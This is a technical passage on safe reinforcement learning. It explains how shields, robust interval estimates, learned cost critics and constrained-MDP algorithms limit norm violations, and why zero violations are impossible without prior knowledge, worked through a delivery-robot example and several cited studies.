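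In the large maze, the supervised Q-learning agent still ate 43 ghosts, mainly because, according to the paper, Pac-Man was sometimes trapped between two ghosts and had to eat one. The norm-guided agent ate slightly fewer ghosts even without the supervisor, presumably because it had learned to avoid some of these traps. A shield with a correct model and a longer lookahead could block the moves that lead into a trap. One norm-guided agent, which gave the norm strict priority over the score, avoided violations in the large maze by never leaving its starting position.

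The supervisor also has an advantage when the norms change. After the designer permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, the supervised Q-learning agent ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones in 1,000 games. The norm-guided agent without the supervisor continued to avoid both, because its inputs did not distinguish the colours. With separate inputs for each colour, it learned to eat blue ghosts but still ate 20 orange ones.

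## Estimating violations when the shield's model is learned or wrong

Suppose the designer's safety model gives the edge of the bed (route C) a slip rate of 0.02, but the true rate is 0.1. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 then allows route C. The robot settles on this route because it earns 1.3 there and only 1.0 on the street (route A). The model predicts 20 violations in 1,000 episodes, but the robot commits about 100.

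Further training does not correct the error. The robot receives 1.3 on route C whether or not it slips, so its estimate for C never falls, and the slips do not change the model either. The designer has to compare the violations with the prediction. If the slip rate were 0.02, the probability of four or more slips in 50 trips would be only 1.8%. At a rate of 0.1, it is 75%. An alarm at the fourth slip would therefore usually show within 50 trips that the model is wrong, but only after four violations.

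An error in the other direction reduces reward instead. If the model's slip rate for C is 0.2 but the true rate is 0.01, the shield blocks C, and the robot gives up 300 units of reward in 1,000 episodes to avoid about ten violations. Counting violations cannot reveal this error, because the robot never takes C.

An absolute shield is less sensitive to such errors. It needs only a list of the possible outcomes of each action, so it would block C whether the model's slip rate was 0.02 or 0.1. It fails if the model leaves out the slip. A probabilistic shield also depends on the probabilities of these outcomes, and small errors add up over an episode. If the model puts at most a fraction $x$ of the probability on the wrong next states at each step, its predicted probability of a violation within $T$ steps can be wrong by up to $Tx$. Suppose the street takes 100 steps with a 0.1% risk of a violation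 at each, and the model's estimate of this risk is 0.01%. The model would predict about 10 violations in 1,000 episodes, but the robot would commit about 95.

### How many trials it takes to certify a route

The designer could test route C before the shield allows it. To show with 95% confidence that the slip rate is at most 0.05, the test must give any route with a higher rate at most a 5% chance of passing. If a pass means $n$ trips without a slip, this requires

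$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

so the robot needs 59 clean trips. At the true rate of 0.1, those 59 trips would cost about six violations, and C would pass with a probability of only 0.2%. The robot can stop at the first slip, because the test has then failed, which reduces the cost to about one violation.

The test also rejects many safe routes. At a true rate of 0.01, the robot slips at least once in 59 trips about 45% of the time, and the shield then keeps blocking a route that is well within the threshold. The designer can change the test to allow a few slips, but it then takes longer.

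| Slips tolerated | Trips needed | Chance that a route with slip rate 0.01 fails | Violations at slip rate 0.1, all trips | Violations at slip rate 0.1, stopping on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45% | 5.9 | about 1 |
| 1 | 93 | 24% | 9.3 | about 2 |
| 2 | 124 | 13% | 12.4 | about 3 |
| 3 | 153 | 7% | 15.3 | about 4 |

A stricter threshold $\varepsilon$ requires more trips without a slip, roughly $3/\varepsilon$. A threshold of 0.01 takes 299 such trips, and one of 0.001 takes 2,995. But if the robot makes all the trips, a route exactly at the threshold causes about three violations, whatever the threshold is.

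A larger problem has many risks to test, and each test can be wrong. To be 95% confident about all 100 routes at once, the designer can allow each test an error probability of 0.0005. That requires 149 clean trips per route, or 14,900 in total.

### Planning for the worst case

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) build a robust shield from such tests. For every state and action, they sample the next state many times and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition probability. The interval contains the true probability with at least the chosen confidence, even when there are few samples. If the robot slips on 2 of 100 trips, the estimated slip rate is 0.02, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.070. After $n$ trips without a slip, the upper end is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$. Lowering it to 0.05 takes 72 such trips, rather than the 59 needed for an upper bound alone, because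 the interval splits the permitted error equally between its two ends.

The method then plans against an imaginary opponent who may choose any probabilities within the intervals. If $\mathcal{P}(x,a)$ is the set of these choices, the predicted probability of a violation becomes

$$\bar p(x,a) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(x,a)} \sum_{x'} P(x')\,\bar m(x'),$$

where $\bar m(x')$ is an upper bound on the violation probability from state $x'$ when the agent acts as safely as it can. To find the maximum, a program first gives every next state its lowest permitted probability. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state.

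For example, suppose a step can lead into the bed, onto loose gravel where the remaining risk is 0.3, or onto firm ground with no risk. Their probability intervals are 0 to 0.07, 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.9, respectively. The lowest values add up to 0.7, which leaves a probability of 0.3 to distribute. The opponent adds 0.07 to the bed, 0.2 to the gravel and the last 0.03 to firm ground, so the worst-case risk is $0.07 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.16$. An ordinary shield with estimates of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.78 would put the risk at 0.08.

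The agent then works with a violation budget, as in the earlier shield for known models, but its expected budget must not rise even under the opponent's choice. By the soundness theorem, if all the intervals contain the true probabilities and the worst-case risk at the start of an episode is at most the limit, every policy that obeys the shield respects the limit in the real environment, both during and after learning.

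Confidence in the intervals carries over to the guarantee, and a designer should include it in the estimate. With a limit of 0.05 per episode and 95% confidence, there is up to a 5% chance that some interval is wrong, in which case the theorem does not limit the violations at all. Over 1,000 episodes, the expected number of violations can therefore be as high as

$$0.95 \times 50 + 0.05 \times 1{,}000 = 97.5.$$

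At 99.9% confidence, this falls to about 51. Higher confidence requires fairly few extra samples, because the number needed grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks.

### What samples cannot rule out

No number of trips without a slip proves that a slip is impossible. The remaining doubt matters little for a single decision, but it accumulates over a long episode. Suppose a street has 100 steps, and 1,000 samples at each have produced no slip. The upper end of each step's interval is still 0.0037, which makes the worst-case risk for the whole street 31%, so the shield would block the street even though no slip has been observed there.

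Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore need the designer to know one of two further things. The first is the graph of the environment, which lists the next states that each action can lead to. With this graph, the shield can rule out from the start that the street leads into the bed. The second is a minimum probability for every transition that can happen at all. If the lower ends of the intervals for the observed next states add up to more than one minus this minimum, the method can rule out any other next state. With a minimum of 0.01, the delivery robot would need 368 clean trips before the shield could treat a route as free of risk.

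An unknown graph also requires a smaller error allowance for each interval, because the method must account for a possible transition from every state to every other. One test environment, a grid with 225 cells and five actions, has 253,125 possible transitions. Dividing an overall error of 5% equally among them leaves about 0.0000002 for each interval. The delivery robot would then need 315 clean trips instead of 72 to meet a threshold of 0.05.

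### Robust shields and point estimates in experiments

The experiments used six environments with very different limits. The last column of the table shows how many violations a shield could permit in 1,000 episodes and still meet its requirement.

| Environment | Norm | Required probability of compliance | Violations permitted per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast mode at most 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 | 500 |
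| Media streaming, variant | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 | 500 |
| Grid with bombs | Stay off the bombs | 0.5 | 500 |
| Grid with bombs, variant | After touching a bomb, reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for another step | 0.99 | 10 |
| Pac-Man | Avoid the ghost | 0.95 | 50 |
| Slippery Pac-Man | Avoid the ghost | 0.5 | 500 |

The experiment compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, one used point estimates, and two used worst-case planning, one with a known graph and the other with a known minimum probability. The other three shields, which lacked the true probabilities, received between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action.

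The robust shields met the required level in the tests. With few samples, they were cautious and earned less reward. In slippery Pac-Man, they could not be built from the smallest samples because no policy met the limit in the worst case. With more samples, their results approached those of the shield with the true probabilities. The shield with point estimates often earned a high reward but frequently missed the required level when the number of samples was small or moderate.

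For example, suppose the delivery robot's designer estimates C's slip rate from ten trips. There is a 35% chance that the robot does not slip on any of them. The estimate is then zero, so the shield allows C and the robot slips about 100 times in the next 1,000 episodes. Averaged over all possible samples, this shield leads to about 35 violations. An interval for the slip rate, calculated from the same ten trips without a slip, extends to 0.31, so a robust shield would block C.

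In larger environments the agent also tends to find the shield's mistakes. Suppose there are ten routes like C, all with a slip rate of 0.1, and the designer samples each one 20 times. Each route has a 39% chance of an estimate at or below 0.05, so the chance that the shield wrongly allows at least one of them is over 99%. A robot that maximises its reward will then take one of the wrongly permitted routes, so the errors on the routes it takes do not average out, even though they may across all ten estimates.

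All the sampling took place in a simulator that could start from any state. The grid with bombs used 22.5 million samples, 20,000 for each of its 1,125 state-action pairs. On a real robot, any violations among these samples would count towards the total. The guarantee also applies only to the simulator's probabilities. If real pavements are more slippery than simulated ones, the intervals can be narrow and still miss the true values.

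The researchers measured compliance on 15 evaluation episodes, with three training runs per configuration. This is a weak check of the stricter limits. In Pac-Man, where the limit is 5%, a policy that breaks the norm in 10% of episodes would still complete 15 episodes without a violation 21% of the time. Where the limit is 1%, a policy that breaks the norm in 5% of episodes would show no violations in 46% of such evaluations. Repeating the evaluation during training adds some evidence, but confidence in the strict limits rests mainly on the theorem.

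### Learning the model on the job

A robot without a suitable simulator has to collect its data in the real environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that learns the task and the safety model at the same time. The designer knows the graph of possible transitions but not their probabilities, and every episode begins in the same state. The agent records each transition, and every 1,000 episodes a program updates the estimated probabilities and builds a new shield from them.

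The default shield allows an action if the agent can then avoid a violation over the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest one. The researchers tested three ways to estimate the probabilities. One gives point estimates, and another gives intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. The default method, linearly updating intervals, starts with a wide interval and narrows it as data come in, but it has no statistical guarantee.

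The intervals require very different amounts of data. For a single slip rate at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 clean trips to bring the upper end down to 0.05, about ten times as many as the Clopper–Pearson interval requires. If the default method starts with an interval from 0 to 1 and gives it the weight of ten observations, it requires 190 clean trips.

A learned shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would correct the shield. When the robot has no data about route C, a robust shield has to treat it as dangerous, just as if the robot had slipped there many times. If the robot obeyed the shield in every episode, the shield would keep blocking C even if it were safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores. In 5% of steps, on average, the agent picks any action at random, including those the shield would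 block.

This brings back the exploration floor that a shield had removed. The delivery robot would take each route at random about 17 times in 1,000 episodes, causing about 18 violations whatever the shield has learned. If C were perfectly safe, the robot would need about 11,400 episodes to make the 190 random trips that open it. It would also cross the bed on route B about 190 times in those episodes and learn nothing from it, because the graph already shows that B always leads into the bed. A designer could avoid these crossings by restricting unshielded exploration to actions whose risk is still uncertain. Brorholt and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, which is to favour states and actions the agent has rarely tried.

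An optimistic shield collects data by using the lower end of each interval, so it blocks an action only when the evidence shows that the action is dangerous. On route C, the lower end of a 95% interval rises above 0.05 after a little over 100 trips, by which time the robot has slipped about ten times. The optimistic shield therefore allows violations on promising routes, whereas under the robust shield the robot relies on random exploration to find out whether a route is safe.

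### Violations during training and risk afterwards

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations in five environments and repeated each run 100 times. In one environment, an aircraft had to avoid another aircraft that changed altitude at random. In the second, an ant had to get around a predator while the risk of slipping towards it grew. The third contained sinkholes. In "crossroads", the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then followed it for 100 steps. In "gravity", it collected rewards near a gravity well that could drag it in.

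The researchers compared an agent using the adaptive shield with one whose shield had the true probabilities and one with no shield. They counted the episodes with a violation. During training, the agents with the adaptive shield and the true-probability shield had about the same number of these episodes in most environments. The unshielded agent generally had more, especially in crossroads and gravity.

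A separate calculation gave the risk of the finished policies. The unshielded agent's final policy broke the norm in 40.1% of episodes in crossroads and 99.2% in gravity, although the agent had received a penalty for every violation. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the more frequent positive rewards outweighed the penalties. In crossroads, the discount factor of 0.9 may have contributed, because a penalty of 10,000 that lies 90 steps ahead would count for less than one unit when the agent chooses its road.

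The shield's results depended strongly on its lookahead. The table gives the average reward and the risk of a violation per episode for the finished policies.

| Lookahead in steps | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: risk | Gravity: reward | Gravity: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
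| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 150 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 3.81 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In crossroads, the shield had no effect on the finished policy at lookaheads of up to 75 steps, but removed the risk entirely at 100. Over 1,000 deliveries, this would reduce violations from about 401 to none. The paper describes a risk at each step of the dangerous road. If this risk were the same at every step, a correct model would predict a more than 5% chance of a violation within the first 11 steps, so most of the danger presumably lies near the end. A designer who tested only lookaheads of 6, 25 and 50 might conclude that the lookahead does not matter.

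In gravity, by contrast, the risk and the reward both fell gradually. Doubling the lookahead from 100 to 200 steps reduced the risk by 2.5 percentage points and the reward by 85%. The shield with the true probabilities had a reward of 19.86 and a risk of 4.5%. The adaptive shield with the default lookahead of 100 had a similar risk but less than half the reward, so not knowing the probabilities mainly reduced the reward.

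The frequency of updates also mattered, and the best value differed between environments. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the final risk from 8.3% to 12.9% in the aircraft task and from 4.5% to 9.7% in the ant task. In the gravity task, the risk fell from 3.9% to zero, but the agent also lost points overall. Each new shield changes the actions available to the agent, which then has to adapt its policy, so the first update often caused a temporary drop in reward.

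### Why robust shields were not always safer

In the aircraft task, robust estimates did not lead to the safest policies, even though they use the worst case for every uncertain probability. Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to the agent's uneven experience. The agent first finds a tolerable route and follows it many times, which narrows the intervals there. A safer route that it has hardly tried keeps its wide intervals, so its worst-case estimate is worse. The shield then keeps the agent on the familiar route.

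Suppose the street is closed and the delivery robot can take either C or another path, D, which has a true slip rate of 0.02. The robot has slipped on 40 of 400 trips along C, so the interval for C runs from about 0.07 to 0.13. It has taken D ten times without slipping, so the interval for D runs from 0 to 0.31. Both upper ends exceed the threshold of 0.05, so the fallback applies and allows only C, which has the lower upper end. The robot then commits about 100 violations in 1,000 episodes, compared with 20 if it had taken D. An optimistic shield would compare the lower ends, allow D and block C.

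In this small example, unshielded exploration soon corrects the mistake. If the robot chooses at random in 5% of episodes, it takes D about 25 more times in the next 1,000 episodes, and D's upper end will probably approach or fall below C's. In the aircraft task, trying a different route requires a series of suitable actions, which occasional random actions rarely produce. The shield also relied on its fallback for most of training in that task, because the other aircraft's random movements took a lot of data to learn. The final risk was 8.3%, above the 5% that the threshold might suggest.

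When the agent explored only within the shield, it stopped trying new actions once it had found one acceptable route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in the ant and gravity tasks the agent missed better ones. The worst-case calculation protects against probabilities that the agent has not measured well, but the designer cannot use it to check whether the agent has overlooked a safer way to do the task.

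### A learned cost critic instead of a model

For a robot with continuous movements, it may not be feasible even to list the possible transitions. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a shield that needs neither a model nor a simulator. It uses a cost critic, a neural network that estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. The agent again has a budget, here for the expected cost, and assigns part of it to each action it might take. If the plan exceeds the budget, the shield shifts some probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost.

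The estimate of violations now depends on the critic's largest error in any state, $\Delta$. If the starting budget is $x_0$ and the critic considers it achievable, the expected discounted cost is at most

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof adds up the errors along an episode. At each step, the critic's estimates can be off by $\Delta$ for the chosen action and by another $\Delta$ for the next state. The discounted sum of these errors is the fraction above. In the experiments, $\gamma$ was 0.995 for costs, so the excess can reach $400\Delta$. With a budget of 10, an error of $\Delta = 0.025$ doubles the bound.

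The total discounted cost cannot exceed 200 if each step costs at most 1. The bound is therefore informative only if the critic is accurate to within about 0.475 in every state, or 0.24% of the possible range. An untrained critic is unlikely to be that accurate, so the bound is of little use at the start of training.

Random exploration requires a further allowance. If the agent replaces a share $\xi$ of its shielded choices with arbitrary ones, the bound increases by

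$$\frac{\xi}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-(1-\xi)\gamma\big)}$$

for a maximum cost of 1 per step. A share of 1% adds up to 134, and even 0.1% adds 33. The designer can subtract this amount from the starting budget, but here it would use up a budget of 10 several times over. The implementation also adds random noise to the actions at every step, so a small value of $\xi$ does not directly describe it.

In practice, ProSh did much better than these bounds suggest. The researchers compared it with five other methods on six simulated robot tasks, using three random seeds. It stayed below its cost limit of 10 throughout training in two running tasks, and after a short initial phase in two tasks where the robot had to circle within boundaries. In two tasks with a goal and hazards, its average cost was below the limit of 5, but some runs exceeded it. PPO-Saute, another method with a safety budget, was also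 safe in these two tasks but earned almost no reward.

Unlike the fixed model at the start of this section, the critic keeps learning from violations. If the delivery robot slips on C, the critic's estimate of C's cost rises and the shield restricts the route. Before the first slip, the estimate may be zero, in which case the shield does not intervene. Like a reward penalty, the method may therefore fail to prevent the first violation.

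### Sharing data between similar states

The methods with intervals estimate each transition separately, so a slip on one paving stone provides no information about the next. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, assume that transition probabilities depend linearly on numerical features that a designer uses to describe every state and action. Data from one place then improve the estimates for others with similar features.

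The method looks for a set of states from which the agent can stay inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. It starts with all states that satisfy the norm. It estimates the probability of staying inside by least squares and subtracts a margin, which is larger for combinations of features that are rare in the data. It then removes the states whose reduced estimate is below $1-\epsilon$ and repeats until no more are removed. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent in the remaining set with high enough probability.

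The guarantee needs separate data for the final check, because a set may look safe by chance in the data used to find it. For example, if the owner runs the 59-trial test on ten routes whose slip rates are all just above 0.05, each has about a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Testing the selected route again with new trips brings the chance of error back to about 5%. Hashimoto and colleagues collect one dataset to propose a set and an independent one to certify it. If the agent reuses the same data for repeated updates, the guarantee no longer applies without a further argument.

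The designer must also supply suitable features and an initial safe set. The researchers describe linearity as a compromise that makes the problem tractable, and they do not claim that physical systems are linear. If the features describe the environment poorly, more data will not remove the resulting error.

The shield was tested on a modified version of MountainCar, in which a car must swing back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The norm limited the car's position and velocity. With 6,000 grid states and three actions, there were 18,000 state-action pairs, which the method described with 108 features. Two learning algorithms each ran for 4,000 steps with 30 random seeds.

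| Algorithm | Shield | Runs without an unsafe step | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | off | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN | on | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | off | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA | on | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The shield prevented every violation in these runs, and its effect on the task differed between the algorithms. By the same reasoning as in the 59-trial test, 30 clean runs out of 30 show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 10% of runs would contain an unsafe step. The car's movements are deterministic once its starting position is fixed, so the experiment tests how well the shield handles unknown dynamics, but not random slips.

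## What must be known before learning to avoid violations

All the methods so far either commit some violations during learning or start with knowledge about the danger, such as a correct safety model or samples from a simulator. A better algorithm could not remove this dependence, because a learner that must never break the norm needs some information about an action before taking it for the first time.

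### Two gardens that look the same

Suppose the delivery robot knows that the street (route A) is safe but knows nothing about the edge of the bed (route C). It could be in the firm garden, where it never slips on C, or the slippery garden, where it slips on 10% of its trips along C. The gardens are otherwise identical, so the robot's observations have the same probability in both until it takes C.

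Let $p_K$ be the probability that the robot takes C at least once in $K$ episodes. The robot can base its choices only on its observations and on chance, so $p_K$ is the same in both gardens. In the slippery garden, the first trip along C ends in the flowers with probability 0.1, so the probability of a violation in $K$ episodes is at least $0.1\,p_K$. A robot that must never break the norm in the slippery garden therefore needs $p_K = 0$, so it can never take C in the firm garden either. In the firm garden, it stays on the street for ever and forgoes 300 units of reward per 1,000 episodes.

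Allowing a small probability of failure does not help much. If an untried action breaks the norm with probability $q$ in the bad environment, and the learner may commit a violation there with probability at most $\delta$, then

$$p_K \le \frac{\delta}{q}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the robot can try C with up to 50% probability. For an action that would always break the norm, the limit is 5%, even in an environment where the action is harmless.

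The argument applies to penalties, constraints and shields, because all three must work with the same observations. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, likewise note that an agent cannot achieve zero violations if it knows nothing about its environment and has no known safe actions.

A designer can get around the argument by ruling out the slippery garden in advance, for instance with a soil survey. A camera that recognises loose soil from the street would also work, because the robot could then tell the gardens apart before taking C. If neither is possible, the designer has to accept some violations and try to limit their number.

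### Learning from violations alone

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, give the learner only a signal that is 1 when damage occurs and 0 otherwise. They consider unsafe events during training unavoidable in this setting and ask how long it takes to find every unsafe action.

Their simplest algorithm tries actions and discards each one after its first violation. An action with violation probability $\mu_a$ is tried $1/\mu_a$ times on average before being discarded. The expected exposure (the number of times the learner chooses an unsafe action) is therefore at most the sum of $1/\mu_a$ over all unsafe actions. For the delivery robot, this bound is one trip across the bed (route B) plus ten along its edge, or 11 in total. The robot commits only two violations, one on each unsafe route, and then always takes the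 street.

With a reward penalty, the robot needed many slips to estimate C's average reward reliably. Here one slip is enough, because it proves that C can break the norm. Castellano and colleagues argue more generally that finding safe actions is easier than finding the best one.

They also bound the time until the learner has found all $M$ unsafe actions among $K$. If it always chooses at random among the remaining actions, and every unsafe action has a violation probability of at least $\mu_{\text{low}}$, the expected time is at most

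$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\text{low}}}\big(M + (K-M)\ln(M+1)\big).$$

For the robot, with $\mu_{\text{low}} = 0.1$, the bound is 31 episodes, and the exact average is about 21. With 95% probability, the search is complete within 124 episodes.

The designer must know $\mu_{\text{low}}$ to use these numbers, but cannot confirm it from data. The same is true of the minimum probability for robust shields. The search still ends in finite expected time, but the robot cannot detect when it has ended.

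Discarding a route after one slip is also too strict for most real tasks, since even the street may carry a tiny risk. For norms that tolerate a violation rate of $\mu$, Castellano and colleagues use Abraham Wald's sequential test. Suppose $\mu = 0.05$ and the robot should keep routes with a slip rate of 0.01 or less. Each route starts with a score of zero. A slip adds $\ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61$ and a clean trip subtracts $\ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.04$. The robot discards the route when its score reaches $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable probability of discarding a good route. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is 3.0.

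On route C, the robot would need about 30 trips and three slips to reach this limit. For a route just above the tolerated rate, the expected number of trips is at most 74. The test has no guarantee for routes with slip rates between 0.01 and 0.05. In an experiment with 1,000 actions, a larger $\alpha$ reduced the number of unsafe choices but made the algorithm discard more safe actions.

In tasks with several steps, the algorithm marks a combination of state and action as unsafe if it has caused damage, or if it has led to a state where every action is already marked. In the alley described earlier, the mark travels back one step with each visit, so the robot may again enter the bed three times before it avoids the turn. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a smallest non-zero transition probability of $\rho$, the expected number of samples until all unsafe combinations are marked is at most

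$$(L+1)\,\frac{SA}{\rho}\,\ln(SA+1).$$

The lag $L$ is the longest time that damage can take to appear. For a grid of 25 cells with four moves, $\rho = 0.1$ and $L = 3$, the bound is about 18,500 samples. But the algorithm never repeats a marked action in the same state, so it can commit at most 100 violations.

This theorem assumes that the learner can try any action in any state on demand. A simulator allows that, but a real robot has to travel to each state and may cause damage on the way. The method also needs a sensor that never misses a violation and a robot that survives each one. A designer can test the sensor and the robot with deliberate, supervised violations, but these count towards the total number of violations.

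Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a square room with an obstacle. They divided the robot's positions, headings and steering commands into 28,224 combinations and ran the method for two million episodes to collect data. A second agent then learned to reach a goal while avoiding the marked combinations. This agent reached the goal in every run in each set of 100 test runs, while an ordinary Q-learning agent failed about half the time after 50,000 episodes. The comparison does not count collisions during the two million preparatory episodes.

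### Violations at every step

Xiong and colleagues give the learner slightly more information. Each state $s$ has a cost $c(s)$ between 0 and 1, which the agent observes with random noise, and a state is unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the total violation is

$$C(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\big(0,\; c(s_h^k) - \theta\big).$$

As with strong violation, staying below the threshold does not reduce the sum, but the sum now covers the individual steps the agent actually takes.

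Their algorithm, SUCBVI, treats each state as safe until the data show otherwise and each transition as impossible until the agent observes it. Before every episode, it works backwards from the states it has classified as unsafe to find actions that could lead there, and avoids those actions where it can. It requires only that some policy avoids all unsafe states with certainty. For the delivery robot, taking the street is such a policy, but the robot does not have to know this in advance.

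Over $T = HK$ steps, the total violation grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{ST} + S^2AH^2,$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The two terms correspond to two kinds of episode. If all transitions in an episode are familiar, the agent visits only states that still appear safe. After $n$ visits to a state, its estimated cost is accurate to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the excess over the threshold cannot be much larger. Adding up these errors over all visits and states gives $\sqrt{ST}$. If an unfamiliar transition occurs, the agent may end up anywhere and accumulate a violation of up to $H$. This can happen at most $S^2AH$ times, because the agent remembers every transition it has seen.

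For the 25-cell grid with four moves and ten steps per episode, the second term is 250,000. An agent that committed the largest possible violation at every step would take 25,000 episodes to reach this total, so the bound is useless before then. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a fixed margin, the total violation stays bounded however long the agent learns.

Xiong and colleagues also prove a lower bound, using a statistical version of the two gardens. An agent chooses one of many gardens and stays there for the rest of the episode. One garden is safe but earns nothing. Each of the others earns 1 per step, but its cost exceeds the threshold by a small amount $\Delta$. In an alternative environment, the cost of one of these rewarding gardens is exactly at the threshold, so that garden is safe. If $\Delta$ is about $\sqrt{S/T}$, the cost signal is too noisy for the agent to tell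 the two environments apart at any point in the run.

An agent that mostly stays in the garden without reward does badly in the alternative environment. An agent that often goes elsewhere in the original environment commits a violation of $\Delta$ at each step, for a total of about $T\Delta = \sqrt{ST}$. The upper bound therefore has the best possible growth rate in $S$ and $T$.

The lower bound applies only to learners that lose at most 1/24 of the highest possible reward in every environment. A robot that never leaves the street loses more than that in at least one environment, so it can avoid all violations without contradicting the bound.

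Both bounds measure the size of the violations, not their number. In the lower-bound construction, the learner has at least a 6% chance of spending at least half of all episodes in gardens that break the norm. Each violation is tiny, but a designer who counts every step above the threshold as one violation would get a total proportional to $T$. A designer with a yes-or-no norm should therefore divide the fixed-margin bound by the margin. The designer can check the margin without a learning agent by measuring how clearly the sensor separates the bed from the pavement.

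### A safe starting policy with some slack

A designer often knows one safe way of doing the task, such as taking the street. The two gardens show that knowing one safe way is not enough for learning if the limit is zero. But if the limit is positive, the robot can use the difference between the limit and the cost of its safe policy to explore.

Suppose the cost limit is $d = 0.05$ and the street has a violation rate of zero. The robot knows nothing about C except that C's violation rate cannot exceed 1. If it takes C with a probability of 5% and the street otherwise, its expected violation rate is at most 0.05 in any garden. It can therefore make about 50 trips along C in 1,000 episodes without exceeding the limit. After 100 trips with ten slips, a 95% interval for the slip rate extends to 0.18. The robot can then take C in $0.05/0.18 \approx 28\%$ of episodes, if we ignore the correction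 for using the interval repeatedly. With more data, this share approaches 50%, the best share for this limit.

In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) turn this idea into OptPess-LP, an algorithm for tasks with many steps. It uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. For each state and action, it adds to the estimated cost a margin that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits. Among the policies whose pessimistic cost is at most $d$, the agent picks the one with the highest optimistic reward.

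At the start, the margins are so large that even the safe policy may appear to break the limit. The agent follows this policy anyway until the policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost $c_0$ and the limit $d$. Policies close to the safe one then also pass the test, and the agent begins to explore.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy during learning has an expected cost of at most $d$, so strong violation is zero. Liu and colleagues call this "zero constraint violation", but the robot in the example can still enter the bed up to 50 times in 1,000 episodes. As in the earlier theorems, the limit $d$ must be positive.

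Pessimism makes learning slow. Apart from constants and logarithms, the agent may follow only the safe policy for as many as

$$\frac{H^4 S^3 A}{(d-c_0)^2}$$

episodes if the slack $d - c_0$ is below 1. For the 25-cell grid and a slack of 0.05, this is 250 billion episodes. The number is a worst case and not a forecast, but the formula also shows that halving the slack can make this phase four times as long.

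To avoid violations during learning here, the designer must already know a safe policy and its violation rate. The designer can check both by running the policy before learning starts. By the earlier calculation, 59 trips without a violation show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.05. Showing that the policy has a slack of at least half the limit takes 119 such trips. The designer has to repeat the check if the street changes, for instance after roadworks.

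Liu and colleagues' OptPess-PrimalDual is for designers who know that a safe policy exists and know its constraint cost, but don't know which policy it is. Like FlexDOME, it combines a multiplier with a safety margin, which here shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$ in episode $k$. The sum of these margins grows like $\sqrt{K}$, fast enough to offset the growth in the estimation errors and the multiplier, so the total violation does not grow with the number of episodes.

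This total is a weak violation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm breaks the limit in the initial episodes. The constant contains the large fraction above, multiplied by a further factor of $H$, so the total can be bounded and still be large. A designer who has to keep every policy within the limit should find a safe starting policy before training, because knowing only that one exists does not prevent the early violations.

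### Smoothness

In the garden argument, the untried action can have any outcome. In physical tasks, though, similar actions in similar places usually have similar results. If a designer can say how similar those results will be, the agent can learn from safe experience about actions it has not yet tried.

Suppose the robot's slip rate changes by at most 0.002 for each centimetre it moves towards the bed. The robot has made 299 clean trips at 50 cm from the bed, so with 95% confidence its slip rate there is at most 0.01. Its rate at 30 cm is therefore at most 0.05. If the threshold is 0.05, a shield can let the robot move that close without trials at the distances in between. If new trips show that the rate at 30 cm is at most 0.02, the robot can move on to 15 cm.

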